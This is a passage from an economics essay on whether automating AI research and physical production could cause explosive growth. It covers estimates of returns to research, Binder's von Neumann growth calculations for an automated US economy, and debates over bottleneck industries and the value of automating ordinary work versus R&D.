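**General research.** The figure of 0.32 comes from the 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, who compared American productivity with the number of researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted a more careful statistical model to the same data and got about 0.25, which would lower the weight from 0.53 to 0.42. The paper also found a more basic problem with the data, because productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that their correlation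 is 0.974. As a result, the 66 years of data carry about as much information on the separate effects as three independent observations. At the usual level of confidence, the data could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The paper concludes that anyone who believes there was an effect needs other reasons.

**Hardware.** The weight of 5 comes from the same study's data on Moore's law. Chip density doubled every two years, which is about 35 percent growth a year, while the 18-fold increase in chip researchers over about four decades works out to about 7 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives 5. Chips are also the study's main example of ideas getting harder to find, because research became much less productive per person even as chips improved about a millionfold.

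However, a ratio of growth rates can be badly wrong. Erdil and colleagues tested this on Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually good records of how much each change improved its play and how many tests its developers ran. The program's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, a ratio of 2.4. The proper estimate was 0.825, about a third of that. If the hardware figure were too high by the same factor, the threshold for automating everything equally would rise from 13 to about 24 percent. Davidson and colleagues did check whether diminishing returns in chip research had worsened over time and found no sign of it.

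**Software.** The 2025 slides took the chess estimate of 0.825 and a figure of about 1.3 for other software, and rounded the weight to 1. Those other estimates, all from Erdil and colleagues, cover a wide range:

| Field | Returns to research, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
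| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Each row uses a single growth rate for the technology and measures effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from the group that produced the estimates, gives more weight to chess because the data are better. The chess estimate is just below one, but its standard error of 0.15 means the true value could be above one.

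Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at language models directly, using OpenAI's annual growth rates since late 2022, measured in logarithms: 1.3 for research computing (more than tripling each year), 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. With computing weighted at two thirds of research effort, these figures imply returns of about 0.96. This is probably too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, whose inputs have grown more slowly than its own. But Ho and Whitfill point out that if experiments need computing power and its supply is fixed, the returns that matter for an intelligence explosion are only about a third of the measured ones.

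Nobody knows whether software research alone exceeds the threshold. With a coefficient of 0.8 the feedback loop fades, and with 1.3 it explodes. The case is stronger if general research is automated too, because even coefficients of 0.825 for software and 0.42 for general research add up to 1.24, which is above the threshold. This result depends on leaving out the computing power that experiments use.

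Epoch AI observes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly fast rates, perhaps because more powerful chips let researchers try more ambitious algorithms. This supports the idea that the fields help each other. It also means that some of the apparent return to software research may come from better hardware, and would disappear if hardware stopped improving. For the same reason, Epoch AI considers the conditions for an explosion from software alone much stricter than those for an explosion from software and hardware together.

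### From the threshold to a date

The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but how long this takes is a different question. To answer it, Davidson and colleagues ran simulations based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of tasks automated everywhere else, output becomes infinite in about six years, a moment they call the singularity. If AI does 15 percent of the tasks in every field it takes 16 years, and at 20 percent it takes 9. (The paper's main text has these two figures the wrong way round, while the caption of the chart has them right. More automation should obviously get there sooner.)

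The six-year case is faster than the nine-year case even though its sum is lower (1.33 against 1.51), probably because it relies on software, which already improves very fast. The column cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. A loop that runs through software is therefore much faster than one that depends on general productivity, which grows by 1 or 2 percent a year.

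Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy just past the threshold could still take many decades to reach the singularity. But growth picks up well before the threshold. They calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate without an explosion.

### Why no task is a bottleneck in the model

All of these results use an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks that AI does and the tasks that people do. Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas case. If AI does a share f of the tasks, the effective amount of labour in a field is

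$$\hat L=(\text{human labour})^{1-f}\times(\text{AI labour})^{f}.$$

The exponents stay the same no matter how much AI labour there is. Spending on the automated tasks stays a constant share of the total, so Baumol's cost disease never sets in, and every additional 1 percent of AI labour is worth as much as the last. The next table compares this with σ = 0.5, for a field in which AI does tasks that initially account for 20 percent of costs.

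| AI labour multiplies by | Effective labour multiplies by, σ = 1 | Effective labour multiplies by, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 1.25 |

In the middle column, people still do 80 percent of the tasks, but the field can progress without limit. This is why modest shares such as 13 percent can cause an explosion. In the right-hand column, the remaining tasks impose a ceiling of 1.25, and nearly all the gains have arrived by the time AI labour has grown tenfold. At Charles Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, the ceiling would be about 1.10.

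The four researchers' 2025 slides list bottlenecks first under "What we do not speak to". In an appendix, they suggest that computing power could hold back algorithms, algorithms could hold back computing power, and energy or data could hold back everything. They also give two reasons for optimism. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and Aum and Shin (2024) found that software tends to replace labour in production rather than make it more valuable. The efficiency gain helps only when experiments don't have to be as large as the newest models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four AI companies and got opposite results depending on whether research has to take place at that scale.

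By 2026 the four researchers had gone further, and in their column they called bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. According to the paper, automation can outpace these bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Research without laboratories, chips without factories

Changing the elasticity would not by itself add slow industries to the model, because research in the baseline version uses only people and AI, with no laboratories, instruments, test animals or clinical trials. The slides start from a textbook growth model in which capital has a small role in research, with an exponent of 0.1, but the software and hardware model leaves capital out of research.

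Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, used American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research equipment and research labour, and found 0.7 to 0.8. An elasticity below one means that research equipment is essential, but this estimate is close enough to one that adding researchers alone could still raise research effort substantially. If equipment accounted for half of research costs and its supply stayed fixed, unlimited researchers could raise research effort about eightfold at an elasticity of 0.75. That would be an enormous increase by historical standards, though not explosive growth.

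In the model, meanwhile, the economy turns part of its general output into computing hardware, and the amount of hardware depends on how good chip designs are. A chip therefore takes the same mix of labour and materials as a haircut or a tonne of wheat. A construction industry that had not improved in decades would slow the supply of chips only as much as it slowed output in general, and an electricity shortage could not affect data centres more than the rest of the economy. Factories also take no time to build, so a shortage like TSMC's in 2026 could not arise.

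The slides say the model leaves out "time to build" and the cost of expanding quickly. These omissions affect the dates more than the threshold. If a factory took three years from order to first chips, a loop could still eventually accelerate, but a singularity in six years would be hard to believe because the economy could go through only two rounds of factory building in that time.

### How many researchers can work at once

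The model also assumes that research can absorb any number of additional researchers, so that each doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same percentage, even when the doublings come every few weeks. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. A robot factory's productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

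Two obstacles of this kind apply to AI research. First, many experiments have steps that must run in order, so more chips allow more experiments at the same time but don't shorten any one of them. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work. They have some advantages over people in this, since a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read all their code and results. But copies of the same model share blind spots. Trammell illustrates this by suggesting that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

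The outcome then depends on how fast the tools and methods for dividing up research improve, such as simulators or ways to coordinate teams of AI agents. If they improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Trammell thinks automated research will probably still cause explosive growth, but says hardly anyone has studied which of these cases applies.

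Past data are little help, because they come from periods when research effort grew slowly. Ho and Whitfill note that economists designed the idea production function for a whole economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Automated AI research could multiply the number of researchers by a thousand in a few years, and no estimate of r comes from anything similar. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. Trammell would give the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to find where extra agents stop helping.

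Davidson and colleagues present their result as "a statement about possibility" rather than a forecast. They say that whether an explosion happens, and how fast, will depend on tasks that only people can do, physical limits on building computing power, and the speed at which AI takes over new tasks.

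## The case that a growing economy can bypass industries that resist automation

Charles Jones and Tonetti model research as if it used a little of everything the economy produces, and Davidson and colleagues model chips the same way. Real chips require silicon, machine tools, buildings and electricity, but almost nothing from industries such as hairdressing. Some people conclude from this that an economy could grow very fast while many of its industries hardly changed.

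People who make this case think of the economy as a network of industries that buy from one another, rather than as a pipeline with stages that every product has to pass through. The slowest stage of a pipeline sets its pace, so 1/(1 − s) is a reasonable guide to the limit there. But in a network, a group of industries that mainly supply each other can grow even if the others don't. For example, a country that makes ten times as much steel doesn't need ten times as many lawsuits or medical appointments.

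The usual example is a group of mining and manufacturing industries. Robots dig up ore, refine it, turn it into parts and assemble the parts into more robots, mining machines and factories. The group can't make everything it needs, so it sells some of its output to buy inputs such as chips and rare earth metals. But it has little use for hospitals, schools or childcare, because robots don't fall ill or have children. Even if medicine stayed as it is today, the group could still grow as fast as its machines could build more machines.

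The Industrial Revolution is a poor example of growth that bypasses a slow industry, though people who make this argument often cite it. Factory workers had to eat, so industry could keep growing only because farming improved too. Most people worked on farms when factories needed workers, and without better farming, a country could have staffed its factories only by growing less food. Farm machinery freed workers for the factories.

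### Basic and non-basic goods

The economist Piero Sraffa's distinction between basic and non-basic goods, from his 1960 book *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities*, makes the argument more exact. A basic good is used directly or indirectly to produce every good, and all other goods are non-basic (Roncaglia 2009, *Basic and Non-Basic Products*).

Electricity is basic because every industry uses it or buys from an industry that does. Concerts are non-basic because, although they require instruments, lighting and a hall, making a violin or a light bulb doesn't require a concert. If electricity becomes harder to produce, so does everything else, whereas concerts can become harder to produce, and so more expensive, without affecting steel production.

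Whether a good is basic can depend on whether people or robots do the work. The mathematician John von Neumann modelled how fast an economy could expand if it reinvested everything. *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu* (Kurz and Salvadori, 2004) explains that he counted workers' food and other necessities among the inputs to production. Counted this way, food is basic because all production needs workers and workers need to eat. Housing and at least some medicine are basic too. If robots replace all the workers, these goods stop being basic, and robots, chips and their inputs become basic instead. Automating labour therefore changes which industries can hold back the rest, and removes medicine and childcare from that group.

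A particular kind of research can also depend on non-basic goods. Laboratory mice are non-basic, since no steelmaker needs them, but a shortage of mice would still delay a cancer laboratory. A slow industry can hold back anything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. An economy that is expanding robots and factories can therefore be held back by slow industries in their supply chains, and one that is expanding cancer research can also be held back by the supply of mice.

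### How fast machines could build more machines

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses official American data to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He sets out the calculations in a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

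The data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting include electricity and ore, and those for aircraft manufacturing include aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017. Binder combines them with official figures on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly these wear out.

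He uses this to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Von Neumann assumed that the supply of labour could grow without limit, which was never true of an economy that depends on people but is roughly true of one that can build its own workers.

For example, suppose an economy has two industries, steel and machines, and labour is free. Building a machine takes 10 tonnes of steel. Each machine in a steelworks produces 20 tonnes of steel a year, and every three machines in a machine shop build two new ones a year. If the economy has 200 machines, it can put 50 in steelworks, where they make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, and 150 in machine shops, which turn that steel into 100 new machines. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 20 of the new ones are replacements and 80 are additional. The economy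 therefore grows at 80/200, or 40 percent a year, and doubles in about 1.7 years if each new machine starts work immediately.

No other split of the machines could sustain faster growth. With 100 machines in each industry, for example, the steelworks would make 2,000 tonnes of steel, but the machine shops could build only 67 machines, and two thirds of the steel would go to waste.

The example also shows that a slow industry matters more if its output is used to build machines. If steelworks needed five times as many machines to make the same amount of steel, it would take 400 machines to build 100 new ones a year. Annual growth would fall to 25 percent, or 15 percent after subtracting wear. If hospitals needed five times as many machines, growth would stay at 40 percent unless the economy gave them the extra machines.

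With many industries, the condition for steady growth is

$$x=Ax+Dx+gKx.$$

x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services used up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the stock of buildings and equipment required. All output goes into one of these three uses. Solving the equation gives the growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* includes code for a more general version of the problem.

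### The results for the American economy

If labour were free and factories ran as they do today, the American economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. Including the cost of robots and computing lowers this to 0.56. Because new machines also build machines, growth at that rate compounds, raising output by 75 percent in a year and doubling it every 1.2 years. The result is not peculiar to the United States. Estimates for most other rich countries, which use less detailed data and also assume free labour, range from 0.39 (Germany) to 0.68 (France).

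These rates are much higher than actual growth because people today consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces what has worn out. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to work in them. In Binder's scenario, robots fill the jobs, so it makes sense to keep building.

Because Binder holds technology fixed, growth is faster but its rate stays steady, even though he calls it an industrial explosion.

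The cost of replacing people is uncertain. The central estimate uses a robot body that costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works day and night. A computer server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 workers relies on a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of how much computing power would match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

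In the essay, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But his table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the growth rate falling from 0.56 to 0.33 if robots cost ten times as much and replacing people takes ten times as much computing. The economy would still grow very fast, doubling every 2.1 years instead of every 1.2, but over a decade output would grow about 27-fold instead of 270-fold.

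The next table shows how other costs and delays affect the growth rate. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as today | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and wells need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
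| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to end up between the last two columns. With every adjustment included, output there would double every 1.2 to 2.2 years, or every three years if factories kept today's hours.

### Delays, energy and consumption

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every ten months, it doubles more than once while materials are tied up in a two-year building project. The table includes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to a construction time of about a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

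Even much longer delays leave growth high. If the average wait were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, an economy working day and night would still grow at 0.46 a year, compared with 0.79 without delays. A slow construction industry would therefore delay new chip factories, but it would not necessarily stop computing power from doubling every year or two.

Metals are a small problem. Miners have to dig up and crush more rock as the best deposits run out, and the copper content of typical ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent. But mining is a small part of the economy, and realistic increases in the cost of metals lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

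Energy is a bigger problem. Building an economy five times today's size with current methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, but only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. If the economy worked day and night and ran entirely on electricity, growth at the costs projected for 2030 would be about 0.45 with solar panels and batteries or 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.70 in the table's mining row for the same working hours. The lower rows are therefore too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels completely.

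Consumption makes the largest difference in the table, and it depends on choices rather than engineering. The last row makes a standard assumption about how people balance consumption now against more consumption later. Binder thinks that competition would push companies and countries to reinvest more. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would have about twice its output after two years. So a government worried about its rivals might accept a lower standard of living for a while, though voters might not.

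### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy has many restaurants and shopping centres but few machine-tool factories. Like the badly divided economy in the steel example, it would have to rebalance before it could grow at that rate.

Binder modelled the transition with 71 broad industries to estimate how long it would take. In the model, electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Machinery and metals grow much faster, because the country now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

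At first, physical goods would get more expensive because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction crews. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

The model assumes that a planner makes the best possible use of every industry's output from the first day. Real investors would need time to find out which robots work and whether anyone will buy what the robots make, so four years is closer to the shortest plausible time than to a forecast. But even if that estimate is off by several years, Binder could still be right that the economy would soon grow much faster than it ever has.

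### Could a group of industries really grow alone?

Critics of the network argument say that the economy is too tightly connected for any group of industries to separate from the rest. Almost every product depends, directly or within a few steps of its supply chain, on the same staple goods, such as steel, concrete and copper wire. A growing group would have to make those staples itself, about as cheaply as everyone else does, or keep buying them from the industries it was supposed to leave behind. A group that could make them all would be as large as a big country's economy and contain most of the same industries. A slow-to-automate industry inside the group would then hold back its growth, as it would in the economy as a whole.

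Supporters of the argument agree that the group would be very large and that the usual limits would apply until it could make most of what it needs. But they reply that much of today's economy serves consumers, so the group could still be far smaller than the whole economy, and smaller even than all of manufacturing. The group could also simplify its products. Some electric cars, for example, already use rigid metal conductors in places where floppy cables would be hard for a robot to install.

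The input-output tables give some support to both sides. This is how the mix of industries changes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*:

| Industry | Share of American output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
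| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries account for about a tenth of output today and would account for 62 percent of the fastest-growing economy, so supporters are right that the group can be small at the start. But the critics are right that a fast-growing economy needs many different industries, because more than a third of it would consist of others, including energy, transport and services.

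The tables also complicate the claim that medicine and law don't matter, because real companies buy some of nearly everything. A data centre buys advertising and property services, and a mining company hires lawyers and pays for its staff's lunches. In a calculation where each industry uses inputs in fixed proportions, any input that only people can provide eventually stops growth, however small it is. Binder's calculation avoids this by assuming that the service industries are automated too. If lawyers stayed human, the robot economy would need to use fewer lawyers per factory to keep growing.

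Bypassing industries that resist automation seems achievable for lunches and perhaps for lawyers. Companies make many of these purchases only because they employ people, and an automated mine would not need a canteen or a payroll department. For other services, it depends on whether companies need them to produce anything at all or buy them because they are useful at today's prices. The tables list only what companies buy, so they don't show which services companies could do without.

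Binder also argues that if machines couldn't do one task in 20 at all, people freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is the same arithmetic as the 1/(1 − s) limit, but he draws a much more optimistic conclusion from it. A 20-fold expansion takes only a little over four doublings, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, though this is a guess. The arithmetic also assumes that office workers and babysitters could all learn to do the remaining work, which might be something like electrical repairs in cramped spaces.

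### The physical work that machines would have to do

Bypassing medicine and law does not help if the industries that remain resist automation. Construction and machinery together make up more than a third of the fastest-growing economy, so robots would have to do most of the work on building sites and in machine shops. The reliance on construction is worrying because the industry has a poor record on productivity.

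Binder is optimistic about this because he thinks intelligence is the main thing robots lack. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have also used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build structures under water and perform surgery. He argues that if a machine can do a job when controlled by a skilled person, it should be able to do it when controlled by an equally skilled AI.

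This is a good argument for work that remote-controlled machines already do, but most building and repair work isn't in that category. By his own estimate, about a third of the work that the growing economy needs takes movement and manual skill, and roughly half of that is outdoors or involves maintenance and repairs. He expects machines to fail at a few percent of tasks at first, particularly those that people do by touch because they can't see what they're doing, and those that involve floppy materials such as cables. Engineers could design new factories to avoid some of these tasks, but old power stations and pipelines would still require them, and someone would have to keep that infrastructure running in the meantime.

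Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks the analysis shows very little about how likely one is. That seems fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and contains no evidence on when or whether that will happen. The calculation is mainly useful for ruling out some other reasons to expect slow growth. If robots could do all physical work, neither a shortage of metals nor the time needed to build factories would keep growth near today's 2 or 3 percent. Economists who expect slow growth even after full automation would need a different argument, such as regulation or a preference for consumption.

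### An industrial explosion with better technology

Tom Davidson, one of the four researchers behind the model of linked research fields, had reached similar conclusions a year earlier with Rose Hadshar. Their Forethought research note, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describes an expansion in three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching them through a phone camera and advising them as they work. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. In the last stage, extremely small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

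Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage, which requires no robots, could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive, better-run organisations might triple output, and office workers who switch to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. These are rough guesses multiplied together, so the total could easily be several times too high. But even a threefold gain would help the industries that Binder's economy depends on, before anyone had automated them.

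For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. This agrees with Binder's figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their two methods. Growth never accelerates in Binder's calculation, but Davidson and Hadshar expect it to, because manufacturers would get better at making robots as they produced more of them, as has happened with many other products. The growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled between one and five times.

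### What faster physical growth would mean for research

Binder assumes no research at all. The economy he models makes more of the same machines with 2017 methods, so his result doesn't depend on whether new ideas are getting harder to find. Such an economy could double its supply of computing power, electricity, buildings and laboratory equipment every year or two, along with the output that pays for them. This would speed up research through both the supply link and the funding link.

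The idea production function gives a rough sense of how much faster research could become. With the r of one third that Charles Jones and Tonetti use, technology eventually grows a third as fast as research effort. If AI researchers and everything they use grew at 56 percent a year, technology would eventually improve at about 19 percent a year. With all the deductions in the first column of Binder's table, including consumption, it would improve at about 8 percent a year, still far above the 1.2 percent that the United States has averaged since 1950. Research could therefore become several times faster even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the usual pace, as long as its supplies grow that fast.

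This is uncertain for some important supplies. The official figures on buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broad industries, so the calculation assumes that a chip factory needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, although chip factories are among the most expensive buildings in the world. It also treats the United States as a closed economy that could make everything it now imports, including the most specialised chip-making machines. If either assumption is too optimistic, computing power would grow more slowly than the rest of the economy, and the shortage would affect AI research more than it would most industries.

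Forethought expects technological progress and physical expansion to affect each other. More factories and power stations would give AI research more chips and energy. But some kinds of technology might not improve much faster until the physical expansion had begun, because researchers would lack the equipment for their experiments. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, so for a time, large numbers of AI scientists could have to share laboratories that people had built for their own use.

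## The case that growth depends on automating ordinary work, not research

Binder's economy can double its output in little more than a year without any new ideas, because machines do the work and build more machines. This suggests that automated research may matter less for growth than many people in the AI industry assume. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for that view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), and they expect most of the economic benefit to come from AI doing ordinary jobs. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all presented faster science as one of the greatest benefits of AI.

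They agree that a technology that could do all research and nothing else would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they don't expect anyone to have such a technology, because AI that could do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, which make up a much larger part of the economy.

If they are right, slow industries limit growth mainly because their own work stays unautomated, and any delay they cause to research matters less.

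### How much past growth came from research

Erdil and Barnett start with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per hour worked into three parts:

$$g_{Y/L}=s_K\,g_{K/L}+g_H+g_{TFP}.$$

The first part is growth in capital per hour worked, multiplied by capital's share of income. The second, g_H, is improvement in the skills of the workforce. TFP growth is whatever remains. For the United States from 1988 to 2022, their figures come to roughly this:

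| Source of growth in labour productivity | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital per worker | 1.0 |
| Private research | 0.2 |
| Public research | 0.2 |
| Other TFP growth (better management, learning by doing, the spread of knowledge) | 0.4 |
| Workforce skills and rounding | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.9 |

Research therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total and half of TFP growth. The figure for private research is an official estimate. The public figure relies on *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), in which Fieldhouse and Mertens studied changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies and credited government research with a quarter of TFP growth since the Second World War. In a December 2025 version, they lowered this to a fifth, which hardly changes research's overall share.

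American businesses and government invest about $5 trillion a year in capital, and firms spend about $1 trillion on research. This five-to-one ratio matches the ratio between the contributions of capital and private research in the table.

A 1 percent increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6 percent, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, a 1 percent increase in research would raise output by about 0.3 percent, half the effect of labour.

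### Why the future could differ from the accounts

The accounts treat capital as a separate cause of growth, but firms pay for many of their new machines with output that better technology made possible. In Davidson and colleagues' model, which includes this reinvestment, a 1 percent gain in productivity raises output by about 1.7 percent. On that basis, research contributes almost 0.7 points instead of 0.4, which raises its share of labour productivity growth from a fifth to about a third. If research also caused all TFP growth, its share would be about 70 percent.

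Fernald and Jones, in *The Future of US Economic Growth*, follow something closer to the second calculation. They attribute all TFP growth to the number of researchers, and conclude that rising education and research intensity explain more than three quarters of growth since 1950. But they assume that research causes TFP growth, so their result can't settle whether it does. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, adds a decline in the misallocation of people and resources, and the three factors together explain over 80 percent of growth. The data are compatible with either a small or a large role for research, depending on how economists classify capital and the unexplained part of TFP.

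National accounts also miss benefits that cross borders. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates how American public research affects productivity in other countries, and American growth figures don't include those effects. Critics of Erdil and Barnett also object that a cure for cancer might add little to GDP, even though most people would value it far more than a similar rise in income.

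A bigger problem is that the table shows how much research contributed in total, when there was little of it, not whether an additional AI worker should do research or something else. Research is the better use by Erdil and Barnett's own numbers. They say the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Suppose AI systems could do a twentieth of the country's work. In ordinary jobs, they would increase labour by 5 percent and output by about 3 percent. In research, they would double the workforce. If a 1 percent increase in research raises output by 0.12 percent (a fifth of the figure for labour), doubling it would raise output by about 9 percent once the discoveries had spread. This assumes that laboratories and equipment doubled too.

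The first AI workers could be worth about three times as much in research as elsewhere. This fits with Fieldhouse and Mertens's finding that government research earns returns of 140 to 210 percent and that the government spends far too little on it. Companies might still put AI into ordinary jobs first because, as Epoch AI points out, a firm captures only a small part of the value of its discoveries.

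The comparison changes as AI workers become more plentiful. A thousandfold increase in research would multiply output by only 2.3 with the same figure of 0.12, or by about 8 with 0.3. A tenfold increase in all labour would multiply it by 4. These calculations go far beyond the evidence, since nobody has observed research growing a thousandfold in a short time. But they show why Erdil and Barnett could be right about the total value of AI even if research is the best use for the first AI workers.

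### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a growth model that doesn't depend on how much research contributed in the past. Today an economy that keeps adding machines to a fixed workforce gains less and less from each one, because machines need people to work with them. If machines could do everything that workers do, output in the simplest case would be

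$$Y=AK+BL,$$

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each produces. Since machines can produce more machines, A is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.3 after replacing worn-out machines, and the economy reinvests everything, 100 machines become 130 after a year and 169 after two. Growth continues at 30 percent a year with no new ideas. If research also keeps raising A, the growth rate itself rises.

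Automating research alone doesn't create this loop, because people still have to produce the goods. With human researchers, effort can grow only as fast as the population, at rate n, so technology eventually grows at rn, where r is the returns to research. If machines do the research, effort grows as fast as the output that pays for the machines, which is the growth rate of technology, g, plus n. This gives

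$$g=r\,(g+n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{r}{1-r}\,n.$$

With r at one third, automating all of science raises long-run growth in technology from n/3 to n/2, where n is the population growth rate. If the population grows at 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year, a surprisingly small gain.

The result depends heavily on r. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that r would be about 0.6 if the average ability of researchers had not fallen as the profession grew. Copies of the best AI model would not decline in ability as their number grew. With r at 0.6, growth would rise from 0.6 to 1.5 percent in the same example. If r is one or more, as it may be for software and chips, the formula has no finite solution and growth becomes explosive. But researchers might also need information that only economic activity produces, such as what goes wrong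 when a factory tries a new process. Then millions of AI scientists would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

The comparison is a little unfair to research, since automating all production means automating nearly every job. Automating research could also have large temporary effects. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. Trammell and Korinek think a burst of research on this scale could speed up the development of machines that automate production, in which case the faster growth would last.

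Industries that are slow to automate can limit consumption even after the production of machines is fully automated. Suppose robots make all the machinery, but consumer goods and services still require human labour. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in those industries is one, and machines account for 40 percent of costs, consumption grows at 40 percent of the rate at which the number of machines grows. If the number of machines grew by 30 percent a year, consumption would grow by 12 percent. With an elasticity below one, consumption would eventually grow only as fast as the workers' own productivity, so services such as haircuts and nursing care could remain scarce despite a huge number of robots.

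### Ideas that nobody puts to use

The use link offers another reason to doubt that more research would produce much more growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, argues that plenty of good ideas already exist and that the economy has become worse at using them. It relies on *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years.

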